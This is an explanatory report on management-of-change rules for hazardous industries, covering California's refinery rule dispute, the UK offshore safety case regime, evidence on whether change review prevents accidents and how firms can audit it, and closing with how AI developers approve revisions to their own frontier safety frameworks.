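### Three changes under both definitions

The verdicts below are inferences from the wording of the two texts, not state rulings. The first case assumes the bypass keeps temperature, pressure, flow and level within their limits.

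| Change | Rule in force | 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a reactor with a bypass like the one at Flixborough, at unchanged pressure | Major: the pipe is new equipment, and it makes a large leak more likely | Not major: operation stays within the safe limits |
| Refine crude oil with more sulfur, but still below the design limit | Probably major, if someone recognises that it will speed up corrosion | Not major |
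| Run a reactor ten degrees hotter, above its upper safe limit | Major | Major |

The Flixborough bypass shows the difference most clearly. The danger came from sideways force on the bellows, and few refineries would set a safe operating limit for that force.

Classifying the bypass as a major change would have brought in people who could see the problem. The rule's examples of damage mechanisms include buckling, which is close to what happened to the bypass, and stress-corrosion cracking, which nitrates had caused in the fifth reactor. The damage review team would have needed someone with expertise in such failures, and managers could not have rejected the team's advice just because it would delay the restart. Under the proposal, the bypass would still have needed an ordinary MOC review by qualified people. That might have been enough, but the refinery would have had more freedom to decide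 who was qualified and how to respond to their advice.

The sulfur example is less clear-cut. The existing definition covers it only if someone sees a gradual shift in feedstock as an alteration and connects it with corrosion. Refinery staff would have to make that judgment under any definition. But the proposal would have removed even their reason to consider the question, although the rule exists because of a pipe corroded by sulfur.

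### The outcome

CalEPA finished first, and its April 2026 statement of reasons keeps the narrower definition for refineries. After Kern County pointed out that the draft would also affect other chemical plants, CalEPA restored the old wording for them. The odd result is that a change that worsens a hazard is still major at chemical plants in CalEPA's less demanding programmes, but at refineries it is major only if it also goes outside the safe limits or brings in a new process.

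The proposal was on the Standards Board's *Agenda* (2026) for 17 September, and the members unanimously rejected it, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *California Board Rejects Changes to Refinery Worker Safety Rules* (2026). The 2017 requirements therefore remain in place, including the three triggers and the provisions on worker participation. Mike Smith, who chairs the Steelworkers' oil bargaining programme, said the agreement would have made workers and residents less safe, as Gruenberg reported in *Steelworkers, Bluegreen Alliance beat oil giant 'safety' plans* (2026).

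One of the association's original complaints was that the two state rules defined a major change differently. The definitions will still differ if CalEPA's version takes effect. A refinery has to comply with both rules, so in practice the broader definition determines whether it must do the extra analyses.

The rule may not be secure. The association dropped its lawsuits on terms that let it sue again if the state did not adopt the agreed text, and the settlement pauses the time limit on its claims until September 2028. Unions had backed a bill, SB 966, to write the existing worker protections into statute so that a board vote could not change them. Lawmakers were still advancing it in August, according to CalMatters' *After refinery explosions, California lawmakers move to preserve safety rules* (2026), but it ended up in the legislature's inactive file, where bills wait without a vote.

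## When the regulator must accept the change: UK offshore installations

The operator of an oil or gas platform off the British coast needs a regulator's agreement for its most significant changes, whereas a refinery under California's rule must study a major change thoroughly but still approves it itself. The platform operator must have a safety case, the kind of document that CSB staff proposed for California's refineries. A revision that materially changes the safety case takes effect only after the regulator accepts it.

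### From Piper Alpha to the 2015 Regulations

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. The first leak probably came from a pump that the night shift had restarted without knowing that its relief valve had been removed for maintenance. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and made 106 recommendations in 1990. The first recommendation was that every operator should have to submit a safety case to the regulator for each of its installations (quoted in full in Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*).

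Cullen wanted the operator to show that it had identified the potential major hazards, provided suitable controls and set up an adequate management system. This leaves the operator, which knows the platform best, to find the hazards, and it fits the British approach of setting goals and letting firms choose how to meet them. But an operator can write a reassuring account of a dangerous platform, so someone independent has to read it. Cullen also wanted operators to audit themselves regularly, and the regulator to check some of those audits and carry out its own inspections.

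HSE consulted on draft regulations in February 1992, according to *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* by Barrell (1992), who was then head of HSE's Offshore Safety Division. The first Safety Case Regulations followed that year. *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* replaced them in 2006, kept HSE as the sole regulator, and still apply in estuaries and other internal waters.

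The present regulations followed the Deepwater Horizon explosion in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. The European Union responded with a directive on offshore safety, which Britain implemented through *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. These brought major environmental incidents into the safety case and required firms to have a corporate policy on preventing major accidents. For oil and gas, the regulator is now HSE and the Secretary of State acting jointly as the Offshore Major Accident Regulator (OMAR). HSE acts alone for offshore carbon storage and hydrogen.

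### What regulation 24 requires

Regulation 24 applies to the duty holder, which is the operator of a production installation or the owner of any other kind, such as a mobile drilling rig. The duty holder must revise its safety case "when appropriate", which includes whenever there is a material change to the installation. If the revision makes a material change to the safety case, the duty holder has to:

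1. mark the proposed revisions clearly in a copy of the current safety case;
2. send this to the regulator at least three months before making the revisions, or six weeks if they concern a combined operation, such as a drilling rig working alongside a platform;
3. wait for the regulator to accept them.

The regulator can shorten either notice period, but its silence never counts as acceptance.

Until the regulator accepts the change, the old safety case stays in force, and regulation 28 requires the duty holder to follow the procedures and arrangements in it that may affect people's safety or the environment. A firm that starts using new equipment in a way that conflicts with the old case therefore breaks the law. Unlike the US clause, regulation 28 provides for emergencies. A firm has a defence if it can prove that following the safety case would not have been in the best interests of health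 and safety and that it had too little time to revise the case.

Under the regulations, moving a production installation to a new location and operating it there is always a material change, as is converting one to a non-production use. A well operation, such as drilling, is never a material change.

The last exclusion applies, even though Deepwater Horizon was a well blowout, because well operations have their own procedure. The well operator normally notifies the regulator 21 days ahead, or 10 days for some work that does not involve drilling. An independent well examiner must also report on the risks. The work can start without a reply from the regulator, unless the regulator objects. OMAR's *Understanding offshore oil and gas wells notifications* reminds staff that this is not a consent process, because firms sometimes assume that it is.

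Under regulation 25, the regulator can, on its own initiative, direct the duty holder to revise the safety case on any matter, as long as it explains why and allows at least 28 days. If it then rejects the revision, it can suspend the whole safety case, which means the installation must stop operating. Under regulation 26, it can also prohibit operation if it considers the proposed measures against major accidents insufficient.

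The duty holder must also thoroughly review the safety case at least every five years and send the regulator a summary within 28 days. This is a much lighter check than acceptance. According to OMAR's *Competent Authority Portal ('CAP') Industry User Guidance for Safety Cases* (2025), the online system does not generate an outcome letter for these reviews, and the duty holder need do nothing more unless the inspector contacts them.

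Between reviews, an independent verifier examines any part of the installation whose failure could cause or contribute substantially to a major accident, and any part meant to prevent one or limit its effects. The verifier must not have been responsible for anything they examine. The duty holder must refer every material change to the verifier for comment, and must tell the regulator the outcome if asked. However, the duty holder sets up the verification scheme, and the verifier reports breaches of it to the duty holder, not directly to the regulator.

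### Deciding whether a change is material

The duty holder decides whether a change is material, except in the few cases the regulations settle. HSE's guidance, L154, describes a material change as one likely to alter "the basis on which the original safety case was accepted". This covers changes to the basis of the duty holder's decisions on controlling risk, and changes that require a review of whether the measures against major hazards are adequate. A material change can be physical or a change in how the duty holder manages its operations.

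This question differs from whether something is a replacement in kind, because the screener on a US plant compares a new part with its specification, while a duty holder compares the changed installation with the argument in its safety case. The size and cost of a modification don't determine whether it undermines that argument.

The industry body Offshore Energies UK (OEUK) publishes worked examples for production installations in its *Guidance on whether a change constitutes a material change*. Each example has a default answer on a five-point scale (yes, likely, possible, unlikely or no) and a list of factors that could alter it. The guidance encourages firms to consult HSE while deciding, but they do not have to.

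The four examples below apply the regulations and L154's test. The last three verdicts are inferences, and the regulator could disagree with them.

**Moving a floating production vessel to another field** is a material change under the regulations, even if the equipment stays the same. The operator must also send a relocation notification early enough to take account of the regulator's comments before submitting its development plan for the field. A fixed rule makes sense because the new site may have different weather, seabed conditions and well fluids.

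According to OGUK's *Guidelines on the Management of Ageing and Life Extension* (2020), many British developments are operating beyond their originally planned life, and new fields increasingly depend on them as hubs. Suppose a new field is connected to an old platform, and its gas arrives at a higher pressure and will keep the platform open for ten more years. The firm has to check again whether the platform's relief valves and fire protection are adequate and whether its structure can withstand another decade of waves. The change is almost certainly material. Even if the gas arrived at a lower pressure, the longer life alone could make the change material if the safety case relied on an earlier closing date.

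**Removing gas detectors after production ends.** *Guidance for UK Safety Case Compliance for Offshore Installations in Late Life* (McKay and Sentance, 2018) explains that a firm may no longer need fixed gas detection once it has cleaned and flushed the pipework. Removing the detectors is likely to be a material change, even though the risk of a gas explosion has fallen and the platform is safer, because the safety case relied on them and on an assessment of a platform full of gas. The firm would not need a second acceptance if the regulator had already accepted a revision of the safety case that described this stage.

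**Replacing an obsolete firewater pump.** The maker of a platform's firewater pump has stopped producing it, so the firm buys a different model with the same flow, pressure and reliability. This may not be a replacement in kind, because the new pump could need different supports, power supplies or maintenance. The firm should therefore put the change through its internal MOC procedure, and the verifier should examine the new pump because the platform depends on it in a fire. But the safety case still holds, so the change does not need the regulator's acceptance. If the new pump delivered less water, the firm would have to reassess whether it could still control the fires described in the safety case, and the change would probably be material.

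Most changes on a platform, like the pump, do not need the regulator's acceptance, so the UK regime adds a regulator's decision to internal MOC rather than replacing it. The regulator sees a change in advance only if the firm identifies it as material under its own procedure or asks for advice.

### If the firm decides wrongly

A firm that wrongly treats a change as material spends time and money on an unnecessary submission. Failing to recognise a material change is more serious, because the revision has no legal effect and the firm may unknowingly be breaching its accepted safety case.

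An inspector might notice that a firm has misclassified a change during a visit or when reading the summary of a thorough review. The portal also has a separate route for uploading revisions that are not material. But if the firm misclassifies a change just after a thorough review, the next review may be almost five years away. The verifier might find a fault in the new equipment sooner, though checking that a pump works is different from checking whether the safety case still holds.

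The legal consequences depend on how serious the breach is. HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, a set of instructions to inspectors on the previous regulations, gives an improvement notice as the normal starting point when an installation operates without any accepted safety case. The notice orders the firm to correct the breach, but inspectors should also consider prosecution. When a firm departs from its accepted safety case, inspectors should act on significant matters and not on oversights that pose no serious risk. Under the 2015 Regulations, the regulator could also direct the firm to submit the revision it should have sent.

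Experience in Australia, which has a similar regime, suggests that this kind of mistake is a real problem. In *Misuse of management of change* (2021), the offshore regulator NOPSEMA reported several cases in which firms had used internal MOC to justify departing from accepted documents without regard for the increase in risk. The firms had substituted internal approval for approval that only the regulator could give. NOPSEMA did not object to using MOC for temporary changes with equivalent or better controls.

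Under the UK offshore rule, the Flixborough staff would have had to wait up to three months instead of restarting within days, if they had recognised the bypass as a material change. A mechanical specialist at the regulator might then have asked about the forces on the bellows. But people who thought of the bypass as plumbing would probably not have seen a need to consult a regulator.

### How the regulator assesses a change

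The regulator's assessment of a material change normally takes 90 days. Under the timetable in OMAR's *Framework Diagram* (2021), managers first check whether the submission is worth assessing, and return it by about day 15 if it has little prospect of acceptance. Otherwise, they choose which specialists should read it and what each should examine. By day 40 the specialists raise any "assessment issues", gaps or errors that may mean the measures against a major accident are inadequate. The firm has until about day 59 to respond. A manager then combines the specialists' conclusions into a recommendation, and a separate decision maker accepts or rejects the revision between days 86 and 90.

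Specialists keep to the scope they are given and do not reassess information the regulator accepted earlier. This saves a lot of time, but whoever sets the scope has to see how the change affects the rest of the platform. At Williams Geismar, reviewers concentrated on the new valves and missed how they affected the path to pressure relief. A regulator's specialist could make the same mistake if the instructions covered only the valves.

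Acceptance is HSE's professional judgement that the safety case contains a reasoned case for health and safety. HSE tells its inspectors that acceptance "does not mean that the installation is safe". The duty holder has to "demonstrate" various things, which HSE interprets as showing them rather than proving them. Assessors look for missing information, weaknesses in how the firm identified and assessed its hazards, and further measures that would be reasonably practicable. They do not verify the facts as part of accepting the case, so a firm that described a pump it had never installed could still get an acceptance. HSE therefore regards an intentionally misleading safety case as a serious contravention.

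The firm remains responsible for the installation after the regulator accepts the change. Otherwise, a manager could treat the regulator's letter as proof that the change needs no further thought.

### Delay, paperwork and the need for skilled assessors

The most obvious drawback is delay. HSE aims to finish its assessment within three months but has no legal obligation to do so, according to its instructions. If a firm responds late or inadequately, HSE may ask it to agree to an extension. The Australian regulator's normal period for a revised safety case is only 30 days, though it can also extend this, according to NOPSEMA's *Safety case lifecycle management* (2025).

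The wait may barely delay a large project, because the same HSE instructions let a firm start building a major modification before acceptance, as long as it doesn't use the modification until then. If construction takes a year and the firm submits its revision in the first few months, a 90-day assessment need not cause any delay. But the regulator may then be judging equipment that the firm has already paid for and installed, which makes it harder to ask for a different design.

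Even a real delay can be worthwhile. Suppose that a new field will earn a firm $100 million, and that an extension postpones all of this income by 30 days. If the firm values money at 10% a year, the delay costs:

$100 million × 0.10 × 30/365 = $0.82 million

If a major accident would cost $1 billion, the extra month pays for itself if it prevents such an accident about once in every 1,200 cases. Counting deaths, which this calculation leaves out, would strengthen the argument for waiting. The argument is weaker for a modest improvement that the firm could install in a week, especially one that would make the platform safer. The regulator can shorten the notice period, but the firm still has to prepare the submission and may decide not to make the change.

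Repeated submissions are another burden, particularly when a platform is closing down and its hazards change every few months. McKay and Sentance report that a firm may need several if it plans poorly, for instance because it changes the number or size of the vessels it will use. They advise firms to fix their plans early and find out how the regulator interprets "material". HSE's instructions allow a firm to describe all its known future modifications in one submission and specify when each will come into use. This seems a sensible way to reduce the work, since the regulator still examines every stage and can see how the stages fit together.

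Thompson and Taylor, two safety consultants, describe safety cases of 800 to 1,000 pages that most of the workforce never reads. The original 17 regulations have grown to 41. A safety case has to be self-contained, and each of the regulator's specialists wants detail on their own subject, so it can cover everything from electrical load calculations to the washbasins. The consultants fear that firms now write to satisfy the regulator's templates instead of questioning their own designs, and call this practice "at best ill-advised and at worst dangerous".

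Thompson and Taylor are probably right that a shorter document would be more useful to the crew. They suggest building it around the safety-critical equipment, with links to the supporting documents, and also consider a "light" version for non-specialists. Their case against the detail is weaker. They question whether a safety case should include, among other things, the sizing calculations for relief valves and the controls for taking a relief valve out of service, but a specialist who checked these might catch the kind of mistake that killed two people at Williams Geismar. They do not want to abolish the regime, and they accept that writing and updating a safety case reduces the risk of major accidents.

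They also understate the regulator's powers by writing that, after acceptance, it can comment only on material changes and failures to follow the safety case. Regulation 25 lets the regulator demand a revision on any matter at any time.

The regime also depends heavily on the regulator's skill. OMAR's specialists cover subjects such as corrosion, structures, wells, electrical systems and human factors, and it has separate procedures for "finely balanced" decisions and for differences of professional judgement. If OMAR lost its experienced engineers to the firms it regulates, it would have to choose between long delays and superficial assessments. A superficial acceptance could be worse than none, because it would reassure people without good reason.

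But self-approval also depends on skilled people, and a small operator may find it harder to employ a corrosion specialist than a regulator that can use one across many installations. The regulator's specialist also sees mistakes at one firm that another has not made yet. The materiality test keeps the regulator's workload manageable by leaving routine changes to the firms, but this means the regulator relies on those firms to tell it when its specialists are needed.

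### The lighter rule onshore

Chemical plants and refineries on land in Britain come instead under the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Regulations, which implement the European law that began with the Seveso Directive. The most hazardous sites must write a safety report, which resembles a safety case. Before making a modification that could significantly affect its major hazards, such a site must review the report and notify the authority, but it does not have to wait for acceptance.

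The firm again judges first whether a change is significant enough to require notification. The Chemical Industries Association's *Making changes at COMAH sites* advises firms to tell the authority even about changes they think don't require notification, and to be ready to explain their reasoning. This gives the authority a chance to object, but the firm can go ahead if inspectors have not replied.

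Stricter rules are partly justified offshore, because the crew live beside the process and cannot drive away from a fire. But an onshore plant has neighbours, as Flixborough did. If the operator of a British onshore plant planned a bypass like Flixborough's today and recognised the danger, it would have to tell the authority before restarting, but it would not have to wait for an answer.

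## What the evidence says about how well it works

There is good evidence that poor change review contributes to many chemical accidents, but much less evidence on how many accidents MOC prevents. To measure that directly, researchers would need to compare similar plants with and without MOC, but US and European law requires some form of it at most of the sites worth comparing. Researchers therefore have to rely on accident reports, inspection records and accident rates.

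### How often poor change review appears in accident reports

Estimates of the share of accidents attributable to failures in management of change (MOC) range from 0.4% to 80%. The highest figure is the least reliable. *Why Sometimes May be Neglected Management of Change?* (Gambetti, Casalli and Chisari, 2013) says a study traced 80% of all large incidents to MOC failures, but does not name the study. *The Contribution of Management of Change to Process Safety Accident* (Piong, Chin and colleagues, 2017) repeats the figure, citing the 2013 article.

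The lowest figure comes from *Practical experience with Management of Change* (Laughland, 2018). Laughland, a safety consultant, searched the European Union's database of major accidents and found that only 4 of 891 reports explicitly involved MOC. In all four cases, the plant had not used MOC at all. He found so low a number hard to believe and thought the reports were generally very poor. A search like this finds a change failure only if the report's writer mentioned it.

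Piong and colleagues classified the causes themselves. They started with over 1,000 accidents from American, European, Japanese and German databases, and kept the 630 that involved some element of process safety management. MOC failures accounted for 149 of the 1,633 causes they identified, or 9.1%. MOC ranked sixth, while hazard analysis and operating procedures each accounted for nearly 18%. These are shares of causes, and an accident can have several. If each of the 149 MOC failures belongs to a different accident, they were involved in 24% of the 630 accidents, or under 15% of the original set.

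The CSB's investigations are more detailed and give a higher figure. Baybutt (2016), in *Process Safety Incidents*, reviewed 68 of them and found problems with process changes in 34%. The accidents had five kinds of problem on average, and some had as many as 13.

For the 28 accidents at processes covered by the federal process safety rule, the share was 39%, or about 11 accidents. That leaves 12 of the other 40, or 30%. With so few accidents, the difference could easily be chance. Covered processes may also be more complex and change more often, and investigators are more likely to notice a missing review where the law required one. The difference therefore doesn't show that the rule makes change review worse.

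Three other studies rank the causes of accidents:

- Wang, Henriksen and colleagues (2021), in *Factors contributing to US chemical plant process safety incidents*, scored 18 factors across 79 accidents. MOC did not make their final list of nine. However, a factor scored points only if it was among the top five for a given level of severity, so one that came sixth every time would have scored nothing.
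- Patel (2024), in *Determination of Common Root Causes of 300+ Global Incidents*, a student project at Purdue University, recorded the two most important causes of each of 331 accidents.
- Al-Douri, Farmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Reports to Insights*, gave each of 81 recent US accidents one main cause. They put 52 of them down to the condition of equipment, human and organizational factors, or operating procedures.

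| Study | Accidents | Causes recorded for each | Result for change review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laughland | 891 in the EU database, 1979–2017 | Whatever the report mentioned | 0.4% of accidents |
| Piong and colleagues | 630 from several databases, 1990–2015 | Several | 9.1% of causes, up to 24% of accidents |
| Baybutt | 68 that the CSB investigated | Several | 34% of accidents |
| Wang and colleagues | 79 at US chemical makers | Several | Outside the top five at every level of severity |
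| Patel | 331 worldwide | Two | Common in 4 of 14 industries, including chemicals and refining |
| Al-Douri and colleagues | 81 in the US, 2020–2025 | One main cause, plus secondary ones | Main cause of 29 at most |

MOC tends to look less important when researchers record fewer causes for each accident, probably because a bad change often causes harm indirectly, by leading to another failure. At Humber, unreviewed changes to a water supply led to corrosion, which inspectors then missed. A researcher who could record only one cause would probably choose the inspection failure.

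A quarter to a third seems the best estimate for properly investigated serious accidents. The share may differ for smaller accidents, since the CSB mostly investigates severe ones.

These percentages don't show how many accidents MOC prevented. Suppose changes cause 10 of the 30 accidents that a group of plants has each year. The plants then introduce MOC, which halves the accidents from changes, and improve inspection, which halves the rest. Changes still cause a third of the accidents (5 of 15), even though MOC prevents five a year.

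This also limits what the studies can show about progress. Piong and colleagues found that MOC's share of accidents had not fallen over time. Primatech's *Causes of Process Safety Incidents*, a summary of Baybutt's study, similarly describes a trend for virtually all the issues to continue. Both findings are compatible with either a large fall or a rise in the number of accidents.

A better study would start with changes instead of accidents. Researchers could take several thousand changes, some well reviewed and some not, and count how many of each led to a leak or a shutdown. They would have to compare changes of similar risk, because firms review the dangerous ones more carefully. Firms have most of the necessary records but little reason to publish them.

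### What OSHA's inspections found

Refineries have had more fatal or catastrophic releases of highly hazardous chemicals since 1992 than any other US industry, according to OSHA. In 2007, two years after the Texas City explosion, the agency began a programme of planned refinery inspections that lasted until 2011. Before the programme began, 73% of inspections had followed an accident, a complaint or a referral.

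Laughland reports that inspectors spent about 1,000 hours on each refinery inspection and found an average of 11.2 violations. MOC accounted for 92 citations, or 9% of those under the process safety rule, roughly one per refinery inspected. Of these, 39 were for failing to establish or implement an MOC procedure at all, at least fifteen years after the rule took effect. The average penalty was $6,859 per violation and $76,821 per inspection.

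OSHA could not inspect every covered plant this thoroughly. At 1,000 hours a visit, visiting each of the roughly 8,970 employers under the standard once every three years would take about 3 million hours a year, or the full-time work of about 1,700 inspectors.

The agency's programme for chemical plants is much lighter. OSHA's *PSM Covered Chemical Facilities National Emphasis Program* (2017) calls for planned and unplanned inspections in every region. Wanko's *OSHA Process Safety Management Enforcement* gives the results for January 2017 to January 2020. Federal inspectors opened 559 cases. They made no inspection in 8% of them and found the plant in compliance in 34%. They found 761 violations of the process safety rule, and OSHA classed nearly three-quarters as serious, willful or repeat.

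These figures give a rough idea of how often a plant can expect a visit. Leaving out the 8%, OSHA carried out about 171 inspections a year:

8,970 / 171 = 52 years

Only half of the cases were planned, so a plant that had no accidents or complaints might see an inspector about once a century. The true intervals are shorter, because some states run their own inspections, which Wanko's figures leave out. OSHA is also more likely to choose some plants than others. But inspections are still rare for most plants.

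Fines are also small. SAFTENG's *OSHA's 2018 PSM citations by NAICS* counts 414 citations in 2018, with penalties of $2.19 million, or about $5,300 each. A firm that expected one such citation every 52 years would pay about $100 a year on average, less than the cost of staff time for a single short review. Willful and repeat violations cost much more, and an inspector can order a firm to correct a violation. Still, fear of an OSHA fine can't be the main reason firms review their changes. The cost of an accident is a much stronger reason, and insurers also apply pressure. Two of the audits Laughland describes, at a refinery and at a chemical plant in the Middle East, followed criticism from an insurance audit.

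Inspectors can check whether a review took place much more easily than whether it was any good. CSB's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2014), a report on regulation issued before the final report on the fire, gives an example. In 2006 the refinery put its staff's recommendation to replace the pipe through MOC but limited the work to a small section, so the part that later burst stayed in service. Chevron was not cited for this after the fire. The MOC clause was what the CSB calls an "activity-based" rule, which required Chevron to complete the review but not to carry out effective recommendations.

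A fall in citations is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues found that OSHA's citations of chemical makers, under all its rules, fell by more than 40% over the 2010s, while inspections fell by about 20%. They thought the industry's performance had improved notably up to 2014. But they also mention OSHA's funding and a change in its penalties, either of which could have reduced citations without making any plant safer. Management of change remained one of the five most-cited parts of the process safety rule.

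### Accident trends and comparisons between regimes

EPA counted 147 accidents under its Risk Management Program in 2014 and 81 in 2023, a 45% drop. Chance alone would shift these counts by only about 12 and 9, respectively, so it probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

The fall in accidents is very weak evidence about MOC, however. EPA's MOC clause was in force throughout the period, so its introduction cannot explain the fall. Plants may have closed, changed what they make, or reduced their stocks to get below the programme's threshold. Firms may also report some accidents late or not at all, which would make the most recent years look better than they were. The count includes only accidents that caused deaths, injuries, significant damage or effects outside the site, so it omits a bad change that caused only a small leak.

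The figures are also weak evidence in the argument over EPA's 2026 proposal. The proposal rests partly on the lack of specific data, but accidents at any one plant are so rare that such data would be hard to get even if the standards worked well. Accidents did fall up to 2023 without the 2024 requirements, but the figures don't show whether they would have fallen faster with them.

HSE has collected reports of offshore oil and gas leaks since the early 1990s. Leaks are much more common than explosions, so a trend in them is easier to see. But safety cases began at about the same time as the data collection, so there is no good record of how often platforms leaked before. The number of reported leaks also depends on how many platforms are producing, how old they are, and how willing crews are to report.

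Comparing Britain with the United States is harder still. In its 2014 report, the CSB argues that the American rules have stayed the same while technology and good practice advanced, and that safety cases are better at making firms keep reducing risk. It lists seven features of an effective safety case regime, including active workforce participation, safety indicators, and an independent, competent and well-funded regulator. If British platforms had fewer accidents than American refineries, any of these features or the many differences between a platform and a refinery could be the reason. The comparison could not isolate the effect of making firms wait for a regulator to accept a change.

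The firm may also matter more than the regulatory regime. Wang and colleagues quote Marsh, an insurance broker, as saying that the best sites have avoided losses throughout their lives "across a range of external regulatory standards". This shows that a good firm can do well under self-approval, but not how an average or careless firm would do, and a regulator's acceptance might help those firms most.

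California has too few refineries for a comparison with other states to show clearly whether its stricter rules, in force since 2017, have reduced accidents. Suppose each of its 11 refineries would average one serious accident every ten years under the old rule. That makes about nine accidents over eight years, or four or five if the new rule halved the rate. But even if the new rule had no effect, there would be about a one in eight chance of five or fewer accidents. It could take decades of accident figures to detect the effect of even a very effective rule.

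### How a firm can measure its own procedure

A firm can learn more from its own records, because it makes hundreds of changes for every serious accident. *Management of Change* (European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2017), which advises inspectors, lists common types of failure. Staff may miss that a change increases risk, assess the risk badly, or not carry out what the review recommended. A firm needs to measure each type separately, because a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

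| Measure | How to get it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of changes approved before work began | Compare the approval date with the start date on the work order | It leaves out changes that never had an MOC |
| Overdue actions | Count open actions past their date, by seriousness | Managers can postpone the date |
| Expired temporary changes | Compare the register with what is still in place | Repeated extensions keep the number at zero |
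| Work that bypassed MOC | Read a random sample of work orders | It leaves out changes that needed no work order |

Gambetti and colleagues suggest more than twenty measures. One of the more unusual compares the percentage of senior managers who think the MOC system is effective with the percentage of its regular users who do. A large difference would suggest that managers are judging the system by its paperwork.

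Laughland mentions a company that cut its uncompleted MOCs from 120 to zero by 2007, which is an achievement if staff did the work. In his own audits, he kept finding more basic problems. Firms often had no clear definition of a change, gave users no training, and did not track actions properly. Some people he interviewed found the system too bureaucratic because it required signatures from so many departments.

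#### An audit sample

An auditor can start from maintenance work orders to find out how often people bypass MOC. Gambetti and colleagues cite a study that found 50 to 100 of every 1,000 work orders involve a change that needs an MOC, and 5 to 10 of those changes are potentially high-risk. They don't name the study, so a firm should treat these figures as an example and check them against its own records.

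A plant completes 10,000 work orders a year. The auditor picks 200 at random, reads each one, and decides whether the job was a change or a replacement in kind. Fifteen turn out to be changes. Twelve have an MOC and three do not, so the estimated bypass rate is:

3/15 = 20%

For the whole year, the estimate is:

10,000 × 3/200 = 150 unreviewed changes

Both estimates are very uncertain because the sample is so small. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 48% for the bypass rate, and from about 30 to 430 for the number of unreviewed changes. The audit shows that the plant has a problem, but not whether the problem is getting better. If next year's auditor finds two unreviewed changes instead of three, that will be only weak evidence of improvement.

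Even if all fifteen changes had an MOC, the true bypass rate could be as high as 18%.

The sample is even worse at finding the most dangerous cases. Suppose that ten high-risk changes bypassed MOC during the year. Each has a 2% chance of being among the 200 work orders, so the chance that the auditor misses all ten is:

0.98¹⁰ = 0.82

The auditor would need to read about 2,600 work orders to have a 95% chance of finding at least one change that could kill someone. It takes less work to add a second sample of jobs on relief valves, automatic shutdowns and control software, and of purchases where the new part number differs from the old one. The auditor cannot use this sample to estimate the rate for the whole plant, but is much more likely to find a potentially fatal change.

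Neither sample would catch a change that didn't require a work order, such as turning on the water at Humber or overfilling the tower at Texas City. To find such changes, the auditor has to compare operating data with the safe limits and written procedures, and ask operators what they do differently from the instructions.

The auditor also doesn't yet know whether the twelve reviews were any good. One way to find out is to give a few completed changes to a second team that hasn't seen the first team's results. Say the first team found 8 hazards, the second found 10, and 5 were the same. The first team found half of the second team's hazards, so it probably found about half of all the hazards there were:

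8 × 10/5 = 16

The two-team method suggests that the original review missed eight hazards, including three that neither team found. It assumes that the teams work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. But some hazards are obvious and others need a specialist whom neither team has, so the original review probably missed more than eight. The second team should therefore include people from another site or outside the firm.

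## Whether internal change review would work for AI developers

MOC controls changes to equipment, operations and staffing. The largest AI developers also need to control changes to their own safety rules. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches set thresholds. A model is the trained system behind a product such as a chatbot, and frontier models are the most capable ones. For example, once a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, a framework might require the developer to block requests for that help and protect the model from theft before releasing it.

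Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted broadly similar ones. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the governance researchers Williams and Freund, 12 companies now have one.

An AI developer that writes its own safety framework can also revise it, and it has the most reason to do so when a valuable new model fails to meet the existing requirements. A chemical firm also approves its own changes, but it can't change physical limits such as the strength of steel. When an AI developer revises its framework, it changes the standard that it and everyone else will use to judge its next model.

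### Who approves a revision

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, propose changes to the policy. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that the company set up to protect its public mission. Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and to record the differences in a changelog. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, has the same rule as version 3.0.

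Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The same leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without the group. The board can reverse the decision.

The second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), was published on 28 May and explains how the company meets Californian and European law. Under its section "Framework change management", the advisory group or any of several executives can propose an update, and the legal department oversees the process. Material updates go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish company "for oversight". OpenAI publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days of the update, so outsiders may not learn the reasons until a month later.

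In some respects OpenAI is stricter about changes to its computer systems than about changes to its Preparedness Framework. For models with dangerous capabilities, the framework requires staff to follow a formal process to authorize, document, test and approve every modification to systems and infrastructure before deployment. More than one person should approve changes to critical infrastructure, and staff must be able to undo a change. The framework does not require OpenAI to test revisions to the framework or plan how to reverse them.

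### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. A developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

Firms can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories send each update of their framework to the EU's AI Office within five business days of confirming it. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

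In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary arrangement that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice. It gives the government power over the release of models, but does not require anyone to approve the wording of a framework.

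None of these arrangements requires a regulator to approve a revision before it takes effect. They are less strict than Britain's onshore rule for chemical plants, which requires a firm to at least notify the authority before making a significant change.

The duty to justify a modification may also not cover the most important revisions. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations, and OpenAI has its governance framework. If SB 53 applies only to those documents, a developer could drop a promise from its better-known voluntary policy without a legal duty to explain why. This is an inference from how the companies have arranged their documents, and a court might disagree.

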